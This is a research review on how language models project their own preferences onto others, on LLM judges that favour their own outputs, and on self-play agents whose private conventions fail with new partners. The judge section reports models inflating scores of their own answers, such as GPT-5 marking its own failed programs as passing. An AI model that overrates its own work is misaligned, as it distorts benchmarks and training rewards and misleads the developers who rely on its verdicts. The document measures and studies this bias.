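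When researchers told Claude 3 that it had chosen to work alone, it estimated that 60% of people would do the same. When they told it that it had chosen the group, it estimated that 40% would work alone. GPT-4's two estimates for this story barely differed (60.0% and 59.7%), but each of the four models showed a statistically significant gap in three of the four stories.

Assigning the choice makes this closer to an own-state test than the original experiment was. But the choice belonged to a fictional student, so the gap shows only that a model predicts a character's choice will be common, and provides little evidence about the model's own preferences. The models may also have imitated the human false consensus effect as part of playing a student.

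### Projection or a belief learned from text

A good alternative explanation for the results on gambles is that the models learned from human writing that people are rational. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people predict others' risky choices to be closer to expected value than their own choices are. If people write about each other with the same expectation, a model could learn it without using its own preferences. Liu and colleagues did not collect people's predictions for the same gambles, so it is unclear whether the models overestimate human rationality any more than people do.

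Some of their other results favour this explanation. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions became less rational and came closer to what people had chosen. So GPT-4o does not expect every chooser to maximise expected value. Its inferences about preferences were also closer to people's inferences than to those of the rational formula. The difference was clearest when the items were electric shocks instead of candies. For shocks, GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.87 with people's rankings and at most 0.74 with the formula's. This suggests that the model learned some human habits of interpretation and did not just reason the problem through for itself.

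But pretraining text can't fully explain why models expect people to be too rational. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a model that had only been pretrained and a version of it trained further into an assistant. In games played once, the assistants' predictions of human choices were closer to the Nash equilibrium, and the assistant predicted more accurately in 57 of 71 usable pairs. In games with several rounds, where people retaliate and build reputations, the pretrained model predicted more accurately in 213 of 235 comparisons. The later training may have changed the models' own choices, their beliefs about people, or both, so projection is a possible explanation, but this result doesn't establish it.

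*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked people and models to estimate the likely outcomes of 121 board games, most of them newly invented. Compared with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 gave estimates that were closer to the game-theoretic answer but further from people's. It was also harder to make GPT-5 answer like a novice than to make o3 answer like an expert. This resembles the curse of knowledge, although the main experiment asked models for their own judgement, not for a prediction of people's.

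Researchers have tested newer models' own choices and their predictions about people, but separately. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that newer models follow expected value more consistently in their own choices. Most older models could calculate it, but gave more weight to details of the scenario. If models assume that people reason as they do, newer models should also predict more rational behavior from people than older models did.

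*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could predict people's recorded choices in economic games and answers to personality surveys. General-purpose models predicted the average person better than models trained on behavioural data did, but they underestimated how much people differ. A model would make this mistake if it assumed that everyone reasons as it does, but also if it treated people as too similar for some other reason.

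An own-state test could separate the two explanations with existing tools. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B towards chosen levels of risk aversion. On new choices, the trained models came very close to their targets (for example, 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045). An experimenter could make one copy cautious and another nearly indifferent to risk, then ask both what ordinary people will choose. If the cautious copy expects more caution from people, that points to projection. If both copies make the same predictions, their belief in human rationality probably came from what the model learned about people.

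The experiment would need a control, because training on cautious choices might make a model give cautious answers to any question about gambles. A third copy could learn to predict the cautious choices of one named stranger while its own preferences stayed the same. If its predictions about people in general shifted as much as the first copy's did, the first copy's shift would not be evidence of projection.

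## Language-model judges that prefer their own outputs

Developers often need to compare two answers when no automatic check can determine which is better. Asking people is slow and expensive, so they use a language model as the judge. The judge may pick the better answer, score each one, or check them against a list of yes-or-no criteria called a rubric. Developers use the verdicts to rank models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and to reward new models during training.

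In many of these uses, the judge scores its own outputs or those of a closely related model, so a bias towards its own answers can change the result. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this bias on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. After adjusting for how generous each judge was overall, they found that GPT-5 gave itself an extra 4.6 points out of 100, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. A few points can change the ranking of closely matched models. In training, a judge that rewards its own habits would strengthen them in the next model. Pombal and colleagues expect this to make training stall sooner, though they did not test it.

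### Do judges recognise their own writing?

Much of the research on this bias goes back to a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model two summaries of the same article, its own and one by a person or another model, and asked in separate runs which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

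GPT-4 also preferred its own summaries, much more strongly than human ratings justified. Human raters chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time.

To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Both became more than 90% accurate. Their preference for their own summaries also changed, and it varied roughly linearly with recognition across all the trained versions.

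Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. A simpler explanation is that both tasks ask for a choice between two summaries, so a model trained to choose its own might keep doing so when asked which is better. The researchers also trained models on unrelated properties, such as length and number of vowels, and these models showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. So the pattern doesn't require training in recognition, and it could also appear if models tend to give the same answer to both questions.

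A test with labeled summaries gave mixed results. When the researchers swapped the name labels on summaries of one set of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labeled with their own name. On the other set, they showed no clear change, and Llama 2 didn't either.

### Separating bias from quality

A judge that usually prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two large models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, while Qwen preferred them 52.3% of the time and Llama 50.0%. By the panel's standard, Qwen undervalued its own answers, even though it looks slightly biased toward them when compared only with Llama.

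The usual correction is therefore to subtract the true win rate:

*bias = average vote for own answer − share of comparisons that its answer truly wins*

The judge's vote is its probability of choosing its own answer. Researchers average this over both orders of the answers, because judges often change their choice when the order is swapped. Llama 2 did so in 89% of the comparisons by Panickssery and colleagues. Researchers determine the true winner with an automatic check where one exists, and otherwise rely on people or a panel of other models. Chen and colleagues' panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

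Roytburg and colleagues split the bias into two parts. Let *a* be the true win rate, *u* the judge's average vote for its own answer when that answer is worse, and *m* its average vote when its own answer is better. Then

*bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − m)*

The first part is unearned credit and the second is unrecognised merit. Suppose a judge's own answers are better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge gives them an average vote of 0.4 when they are worse and 0.8 when they are better. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and its bias is 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04. The two parts add up to 0.28, so 28% of its votes go to the wrong answer. Most of these errors cancel out in the bias, so Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on *u*, the unearned self-preference.

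A high *u* can still come from poor judgement, because a judge that guesses at random will vote for its own worse answer half the time. The smallest judge that Chen and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5 0.5B, had a bias of 41.7 percentage points when they paired it with Llama 3.1 70B. Random guessing would have produced about the same bias if the small model's answers truly won 8% of the comparisons.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

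The answer swap by Roytburg and colleagues, described earlier, corrects for poor judgement. In the example above, the judge gave its own worse answers an average vote of 0.40. If its average vote for another model's equally wrong answers is 0.35, only the difference of 0.05 comes from the answers being its own. The unearned credit due to self-preference is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, not 0.16.

The table averages their results across judges. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that a panel or another model preferred the competing answer.

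| Task | Number of judges | Vote for own wrong answer | Extra vote compared with others' wrong answers (points) | Lowest and highest judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 11 | 39% | 2.0 | −5.1 to 20.0 |
| Programming | 11 | 33% | 4.4 | −0.4 to 10.3 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 11 | 49% | 6.9 | −12.6 to 23.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 33% | −2.5 | −7.6 to 6.5 |
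| Translation | 3 | 32% | 4.8 | 3.1 to 8.1 |
| Open-ended requests | 8 | 38% | 6.6 | −2.3 to 22.9 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 35% | 11.0 | 9.1 to 12.3 |
| News summaries | 2 | 48% | −20.7 | −22.8 to −17.8 |

The detailed results show that the 89.6% mentioned earlier is the share of self-preference that this control removes, though the paper's abstract can be read to mean the share that remains. The figure is an average over 50 pairings of a judge with a task, excluding the news summaries. It slightly overstates the control's effect, because when a judge preferred the other model's wrong answer, the reduction counted as more than 100%. Capping those cases at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

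The bias that remains after the control is concentrated in larger models. Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers about 20 points more than for others' in both maths and multiple-choice questions, although the maths result rests on only 20 wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B showed no extra preference for itself in maths, programming or multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues had concluded that larger judges are less biased, probably in part because small judges that guess look biased without the control. Both findings can be true, since a larger model gives fewer wrong answers and so has fewer chances to favour them.

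The results for news summaries need more caution. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave much higher votes to other models' losing summaries than to their own, but the replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Losing summaries vary in quality, so the newer models' summaries may have been better. The control works best where answers are clearly right or wrong.

### Keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge

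Another approach is to compare how different judges rate the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* did this with 620 medical questions from practising physicians. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Their bias towards their own answers averaged 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric made little difference (the average was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions).

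Other measures from the same study rank the judges differently. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, so most of those wins were deserved. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, probably because it scored answers harshly in general but was less harsh on its own.

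Some judges seem to undervalue their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both came from other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%.

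Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences for style or length, but it probably doesn't. Each of the other models' answers can serve as the designated one, so a preference for long answers averages out of the baseline. That preference would still affect a comparison that includes the judge's own answer if the judge usually writes long answers. The result therefore shows that some judges favor their own answers and others disfavor them, but not whether they respond to authorship or to features of the text.

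### Overrating one's own failures

Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges for self-preference on rubrics with criteria that a program can check, which might seem to leave less room for bias. Examples include whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a particular test. They looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided each judge's error rate on its own outputs by its average error rate on the outputs of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

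For simple instructions, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but clearly above 1 for only two. For programming, it was clearly above 1 for eight judges. The most extreme case was GPT-5, which wrongly judged that its own programs had passed 38% of the tests they had failed (128 of 337). It made the same mistake on only 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs had failed, which gives a ratio of about 20.

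A strong programmer's mistakes may be harder for anyone to spot. To check this, the researchers grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5 passed none of its own failed programs in the easiest group, but its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the harder groups. When the researchers looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed, GPT-5 was still between 5 and 12 times as likely to pass its own program. Difficulty seems to explain some of the gap, but far from all of it.

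### Recognition, familiarity or a shared mistake

If judges favour answers because they recognise them as their own, the bias should be strongest where recognition succeeds. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judges correctly claimed as their own and 0.72 for their own programs that they failed to claim. The difference was smaller for medical answers (1.01 against 0.78) and smaller still for simple instructions. But a judge may claim a program because it looks correct, so approval could lead to recognition as well as result from it.

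Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without differences in writing style. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that they or other models had picked from a shared list, so the wording did not show who had picked them. Self-preference disappeared, and the models slightly favoured other models' sets. Each model's picks still had a recognisable pattern, so this is some evidence against the idea that models simply apply the same taste when they produce and when they judge.

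When Chae and colleagues labelled the sets as the judge's own or another model's, the judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to the others, regardless of which model had made them. In the medical study, however, showing the models' names slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Perhaps the judges did not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with themselves. Belief about authorship can bias a judge, but it isn't needed for the bias seen in blind tests.

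Judges may also prefer text that is familiar to them. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is lower when a model finds the text more predictable. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that most of the judges tested rated low-perplexity answers higher, and that many did so more strongly than human raters. This happened even when the judge had written neither answer, so the researchers suggest that familiarity may be the fundamental cause of self-preference.

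Later results suggest that familiarity is only part of the cause. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs within the quarter that each judge found most familiar. The ratio was still 1.48 for programs, but it was close to 1 for medical answers (1.03) and simple instructions (0.94). The less familiar quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative. In comparisons of answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that a judge's preference correlated only weakly (−0.3 to −0.4) with the difference in perplexity.

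Length also affects self-preference, but inconsistently. Pombal and colleagues found a ratio of 0.90 for each judge's shortest programs and 5.32 for its longest. In the medical study, judges generally preferred longer answers, but they favoured themselves less when their own answer to a question was longer than usual. They did the reverse when judging whole conversations with patients. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) compared summaries of similar length and found no self-preference in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, though it could have detected only a fairly large effect.

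The bias often extends to related models, which is hard to explain by self-recognition alone. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes judges' rankings of their own answers, which the study does not separate from their rankings of a sibling's. But if both published figures are simple averages, they imply that judges favoured their own answers by about 1.4 places and their sibling's by about 1.2. In programming, GPT-OSS-120b overrated GPT-5's failures even more than its own (a ratio of 8.95, compared with 5.97 for its own). *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that work similarly to them.

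Related models may share mistakes as well as a style. Suppose a model misreads a programming problem and writes code for the wrong task. A judge that misreads the problem in the same way will rate the code as correct, even if it does not recognise the code or like its style. The judge should make the same error about anyone's code that contains the same misreading.

Roytburg and colleagues came close to testing this by using only replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Across maths, programming and multiple-choice questions, eight of the 11 judges then showed no extra preference for their own answers. The other three still did, by 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B. Agreement with the final answer cannot fully explain these three results. Two models can reach the same wrong answer in different ways, so these judges may have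 preferred their own reasoning.

Shared mistakes remain a plausible explanation for GPT-5's very high ratio in programming. Two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, and GPT-5 might detect only the bugs that it wouldn't have written. Pombal and colleagues could not measure GPT-5's perplexity, because OpenAI does not publish the model's internal numbers, and did not include GPT-5 in the recognition test. A direct test would have another model rewrite GPT-5's faulty programs in that other model's style while keeping the bugs. If GPT-5 still judged the programs correct, the shared mistakes would be the cause.

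### Does reasoning first help?

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether five judges were fairer when they worked through both answers before voting. The results depended on the task. The extra vote for the judge's own wrong answers fell for all five on multiple-choice questions and for four of them in programming, but rose for three in maths. For Qwen2.5 14B in maths, it rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. These comparisons are rough because the runs with and without reasoning covered different numbers of wrong answers.

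Models trained to reason at length also show the bias. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Qwen 32B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 overestimated its win rate by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version. In the rubric study, letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason a little on simple instructions raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. The ratio can rise even when a judge overrates itself less often, if its errors about other models fall faster. The uncertainty ranges also overlapped, so reasoning may not have made the judge less fair, but it clearly didn't remove the bias.

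### When is a judge predicting another mind?

Many of these tests do not ask the judge to predict what anyone else thinks. Whether a program passes a test does not depend on taste, so when GPT-5 approves its own faulty code, it makes a mistake about the code. Roytburg and colleagues asked the judge which news summary it preferred. A model that picks its own may have answered correctly, even if the answer is of little use to a developer who wants to know what readers prefer.

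When a model judges answers in place of human raters, it is predicting their judgments. In the medical study, each judge was told that it was "an expert US physician", so its ranking can be read as an estimate of how a physician would rank the answers. But the study's review by physicians was still incomplete, so it can't show whether the judges projected their own preferences onto physicians. The rankings show only that each judge disagrees with the other models about its own answers, and physicians might agree with the judge or with the other models.

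A judge's own preferences distort its estimate of what people like only where people don't share those preferences. The perplexity results come closest to showing such a case because they compare judges directly with people. Wataoka and colleagues found that how predictable a text was to a judge was more strongly associated with the ratings of many judges than with those of people. If a developer uses the judges' ratings to estimate what people will like, the extra weight on predictability looks like self-projection, because predictability depends on the model. However, the comparison is correlational, and predictable text may have other qualities that raise judges' ratings.

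An own-state test could settle whether a judge is projecting its own taste onto readers. The experimenter would train the judge on a new style until that style becomes familiar, then ask it in separate runs which answer it prefers and which answer a particular group of readers will prefer. If both choices shift towards the new style, the judge is projecting. If only its own preference shifts, the judge can set its taste aside when asked to, and developers might get fairer scores just by asking what those readers will prefer.

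## Conventions learned in self-play that fail with other partners

Many AI agents have to work with a partner. Developers often train them through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The method has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but in cooperative games it often produces agents that play very well with their own copies and badly with any other partner.

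This problem is harder to see in competitive games because an opponent's mistakes usually help the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent prepares for its opponent's best move and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent plays badly. In the cooperative game, it expects its partner to help it get 8 points, but gets only 1 if the partner chooses differently.

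### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show the source of the problem. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they earn its payoff, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers have a payoff of 1.0 and one has a payoff of 0.9.

At the start of self-play, the agent and its copy pull levers at random. Eventually they match on, say, the fourth lever, and the reward makes both slightly more likely to pull it again. That makes another match there more likely, and so on until they pull nothing else. They now earn 1.0 every time, the most the game allows. In another run, the lucky early matches happen on a different lever, and that pair settles on it instead. Each pair has learned a convention, a shared way of acting that works only because both partners follow it.

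Now take one agent from each of two such runs and have them play together. Each always pulls one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, so they match one time in nine and earn on average

*1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11*

Two agents would earn 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever. But agents learn to avoid it in self-play, because a pair that trains together can always earn more by both pulling one of the others.

Here, an agent scores an average of 1.0 with the partner it trained with (self-play) and 0.11 with agents that trained separately (cross-play). Researchers use cross-play as an easy-to-run test of zero-shot coordination, or cooperation with a partner the agent never met in training.

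Even the sensible choice in this game, the 0.9 lever, relies on the partner being similar. A player who pulls it is counting on the other player to notice that it is the only lever that stands out, and earns nothing if the partner picks one of the other nine. Hu and colleagues deliberately gave the levers no labels or order that both players could see. With a real row of levers, two people might both choose the leftmost.

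The lever agents may not be projecting, since they store a probability for each lever but no separate estimate of what the partner will do. The assumption that the partner is a copy comes from the training set-up the developers chose. It has the same effect as full projection (*w* = 1).

### Hanabi with human partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with many more opportunities for private conventions. Its cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5. Players build a stack of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and the third wrong play ends the game. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. A hint points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Hints are limited, so players can gain a lot by giving them extra meanings.

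In Hu and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their own partners but only 2.52 in cross-play. One agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another treated the same hint as an instruction to play the second. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already reported that learning agents from separate runs scored barely above zero together.

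Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two bots. One was trained with an improved self-play method and had a good cross-play score, 20.99, with agents whose training differed only in its random numbers. But people averaged 9.15 with it, and 85% of their games ended in a third wrong play. They averaged 15.75 with the other bot, which was trained by Other-Play, a method that shuffles the colours during training to discourage private meanings. So agents trained by the same method can play far better with each other than with people.

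People don't necessarily prefer to play with the agent that scores higher. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people each played three games with the Other-Play bot and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. They were not told which bot was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and felt that it understood them better. The three players who reached 24 points with the Other-Play bot all gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference rating.

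Experienced players rated the Other-Play bot worse than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One player complained about the Other-Play bot, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Siu and colleagues point out that Other-Play assumes its partners have also prepared to play with strangers. Human players usually agree on conventions before a game and review them afterwards, so an expert may expect hints to have meanings the bot never learned.

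### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues tested agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in pots, wait for the soup and deliver it. They recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in five kitchens. An agent that had practised with a model of human play outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two.

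In one kitchen, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, and it waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In another, where the cooks walk around a ring, the agents would only go in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which Carroll and colleagues think is why the agents' disadvantage was smaller with real people than with a program that imitated human play.

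They explain the results by saying that self-play agents "expect the other player to be like themselves". Their evidence is that the agents' own move probabilities were poor predictions of what people did. That shows that people played differently from the agents, but the agents may never have made a prediction about people.

A planning program in the same study is a much clearer case of projection. At each step it calculated the best joint plan for both cooks, made its own first move, and planned again once its partner had moved. Its prediction of its partner came from the same calculation as its own move, so any change in how it planned would also have changed the prediction. It did very well with a copy of itself and badly with the program that imitated people. Much of the drop in performance seemed to come from assuming that the partner would move as efficiently as possible, when people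 are much slower.

### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations

An agent can also fail with a new partner simply because the partner leads it into situations it has never seen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob could guess correctly with any Alice, without any convention. But Bobs trained through self-play failed with other Alices, because they had only learned about the few bulbs that their own Alice lit.

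The same problem explains most of the cross-play gap in the original Overcooked kitchens. Gessler and colleagues still trained agents only with their own copies, but started them from a wider range of situations. This raised the cross-play score from 59 to 140 in the hardest kitchen, and from 138 to 193 in another, close to the self-play score of 200. Agents in these kitchens had mostly lacked experience, and had little need to agree on conventions.

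The planner could work out a new plan from any position, so inexperience does not explain its failure. Agents can also pass the cross-play test but still have habits that cause trouble with people. In the kitchen where the earlier agent ignored the bottom pot, Gessler and colleagues' agents scored 278 in both self-play and cross-play, but they may all have learned compatible habits.

Gessler and colleagues then designed new kitchens in which only one cook can see which recipe to make. In two kitchens, called Demo Cook, the other cook has to infer the recipe from the first cook's actions, such as which ingredient they put in the pot. In the simpler one, self-play agents scored an average of 172 with their own partners but 36 in cross-play. Some agents had learned to signal the recipe by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, agents often stalled or kept delivering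 the wrong dish.

Even in this kitchen, practice in more varied situations raised the cross-play score to 112, so inexperience again explained much of the gap. Such practice helped much less in the other new kitchens. In one where cooks learn only from feedback on their deliveries, the cross-play score rose from −81 to −55, compared with a self-play score of 161. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

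### The convention gap

A low cross-play score can reveal that two conventions clash, but it does not show how often partners rely on conventions when they play well together. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a way to detect this in Hanabi. For each card a player plays, they calculate the chance that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compare the average of these chances with what happened:

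*convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate*

Suppose hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to the numbers 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card will fit only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. Eight unseen cards match the hints: two blue 4s and one each of red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5. Three of the eight would fit, so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in this position failed only 10% of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points, probably because they took the partner's hint as a signal to play the card.

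| Who played the card | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Convention gap (points) | Plays with no predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | 42.1% |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 | 35.1% |
| AI agents with AI partners | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 | 81.7% |

With a fair shuffle and players who use only what happens in the game, a true gap other than zero means that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content. It does not prove that the players shared a convention, because a partner who prefers to hint playable cards also creates a positive gap. One simple program that always played the hinted card reached +15.5 points with such a partner.

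A gap near zero can be just as misleading. An agent that plays only cards that are certain to fit will always have a gap of zero, however informative its partner is. Most plays in the AI pairs were of this kind. The agents were also rule-based programs, so their −0.6 is weak evidence about AI in general. Fukushima and colleagues also tested agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, a method that trains agents in successive levels. The gap was +1.6 points for the first level, which learns to read hints almost literally, and +21.7 for the fifth, which infers much more from them.

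The gap also depends on the partner. People had a gap of about +24 points with an AI agent that reasoned about the intentions behind hints, but only +6 with one that did not. The cards they chose were similarly risky with both agents, but they failed 14.4% of the time with the agent that reasoned about intentions and 34.4% with the other. The difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same people's games with both agents.

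When people played cards that no hint had pointed to, they failed less often than predicted with human partners (22.3% against 68.5%) but more often than predicted with AI partners (84.3% against 72.2%). They may have been projecting their own conventions onto the AI agents, reading meanings into the agents' behaviour that were not there. But failing more often than predicted can't confirm this by itself, and the two groups contained different people. The human pairs came from an online platform whose players teach each other a system of conventions.

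*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) examines which situations produce the gap. People and agents differed most after hints that point to one card but mean the partner should play another. After such a colour hint, the gap was +61.3 points for people and +13.7 for the fifth-level agents. Those agents still scored higher on average than people (24.2 against 18.5). Agents can therefore play extremely well together, using a lot of unstated meaning, without having learned some of the conventions that people use.

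### Coding agents that cooperate with strangers

Language models have recently coordinated with unfamiliar partners much better than self-play agents have. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models up to two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game. Each model could test and revise its program only by running it with a copy of that program. The researchers repeated this six times per model, with differently worded instructions and no contact between runs, then paired the finished programs. The table shows each self-play score in the OvercookedV2 kitchens, followed by the cross-play score.

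| Kitchen | Agents trained by self-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Recipe button, simple | 154 / −55 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Recipe button, ring | 164 / −12 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Delivery feedback, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Delivery feedback, wide | 194 / −30 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

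In the recipe-button kitchens, one cook can give up points to show the other the recipe. Partners who trained together can use a private signal that loses fewer points, which may be why the older agents scored higher there in self-play. The coding agents gave up a few points to use a method that works with other partners, as players do when they pull the 0.9 lever.

Programs from different companies' models also worked well together. Their cross-play scores beat the best published results for earlier methods in every OvercookedV2 kitchen tested, though some pairs still scored lower than their programs did with copies of themselves. The strongest models, Astra and Fable, made the best pair. Weaker models did worse, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 54 in self-play and 8 in cross-play in the simpler delivery-feedback kitchen.

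Memory of the benchmark from training data is unlikely to explain the models' results. Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and it also did well in two new ones. In the first new kitchen, Astra scored 74 in self-play and 66 in cross-play, while agents trained by self-play scored 90 and 31. In the second, Astra scored 81 and 77, while the agents trained by self-play scored 80 and 36.

The instructions mattered too. Chirra and colleagues told the models that their partners would be independent programs, and warned them against conventions that work only with a copy. When the researchers instead asked only for the highest self-play score, the gap between self-play and cross-play was larger for stronger models. These models are better at both inventing and avoiding private conventions.

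The researchers also tested whether models could follow Hanabi conventions explained in words. They gave the models a beginner's guide to the H-group system, which many experienced players use. They then paired the resulting programs with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows H-group rules, and with bots trained on more than 147,000 games to imitate human players. In these tests, a game that ends in a third wrong play scores zero, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the earlier studies.

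| Agent | Cross-play with its own kind | With the H-group bot | With bots that imitate people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, fourth level | 23.76 | 5.19 | 19.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.74 | 7.42 | 15.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the guide | 18.26 | 18.54 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.35 | 12.38 | 18.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the guide | 19.09 | 18.21 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.43 | 12.09 | 17.02 |
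| GPT-6 Astra with the guide | 21.11 | 19.98 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 14.87 | 19.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with the guide | 20.80 | 20.25 | 18.17 |

The guide helped every model with the H-group bot, and Fable's score came close to the 21.05 that the bot gets with a copy of itself. With the bots that imitate people, the guide raised the scores of the two GPT models but lowered those of the two Claude models. Knowing a partner's conventions helps when the partner follows them, but people's play may vary more than the guide suggests.

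### Escape from projection or agreement among similar minds

The coding agents may have succeeded because they set their own habits aside and planned for a partner who might not share them. Or they may have written whatever seemed natural to them, and other models found it natural too because they had trained on much of the same text, much as two people might both pull the leftmost lever. In that case, projection would cause no error, as when an agent is paired with its exact copy.

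Writing a different program when told about strangers is good evidence against the simplest form of projection, because a model that treated every partner as its copy would have had no reason to do so. Fable even wrote alternative partners to test its program against. Some of the finished programs also detect when a partner isn't following a convention and try to establish a new one, so they depend less on guessing correctly in advance.

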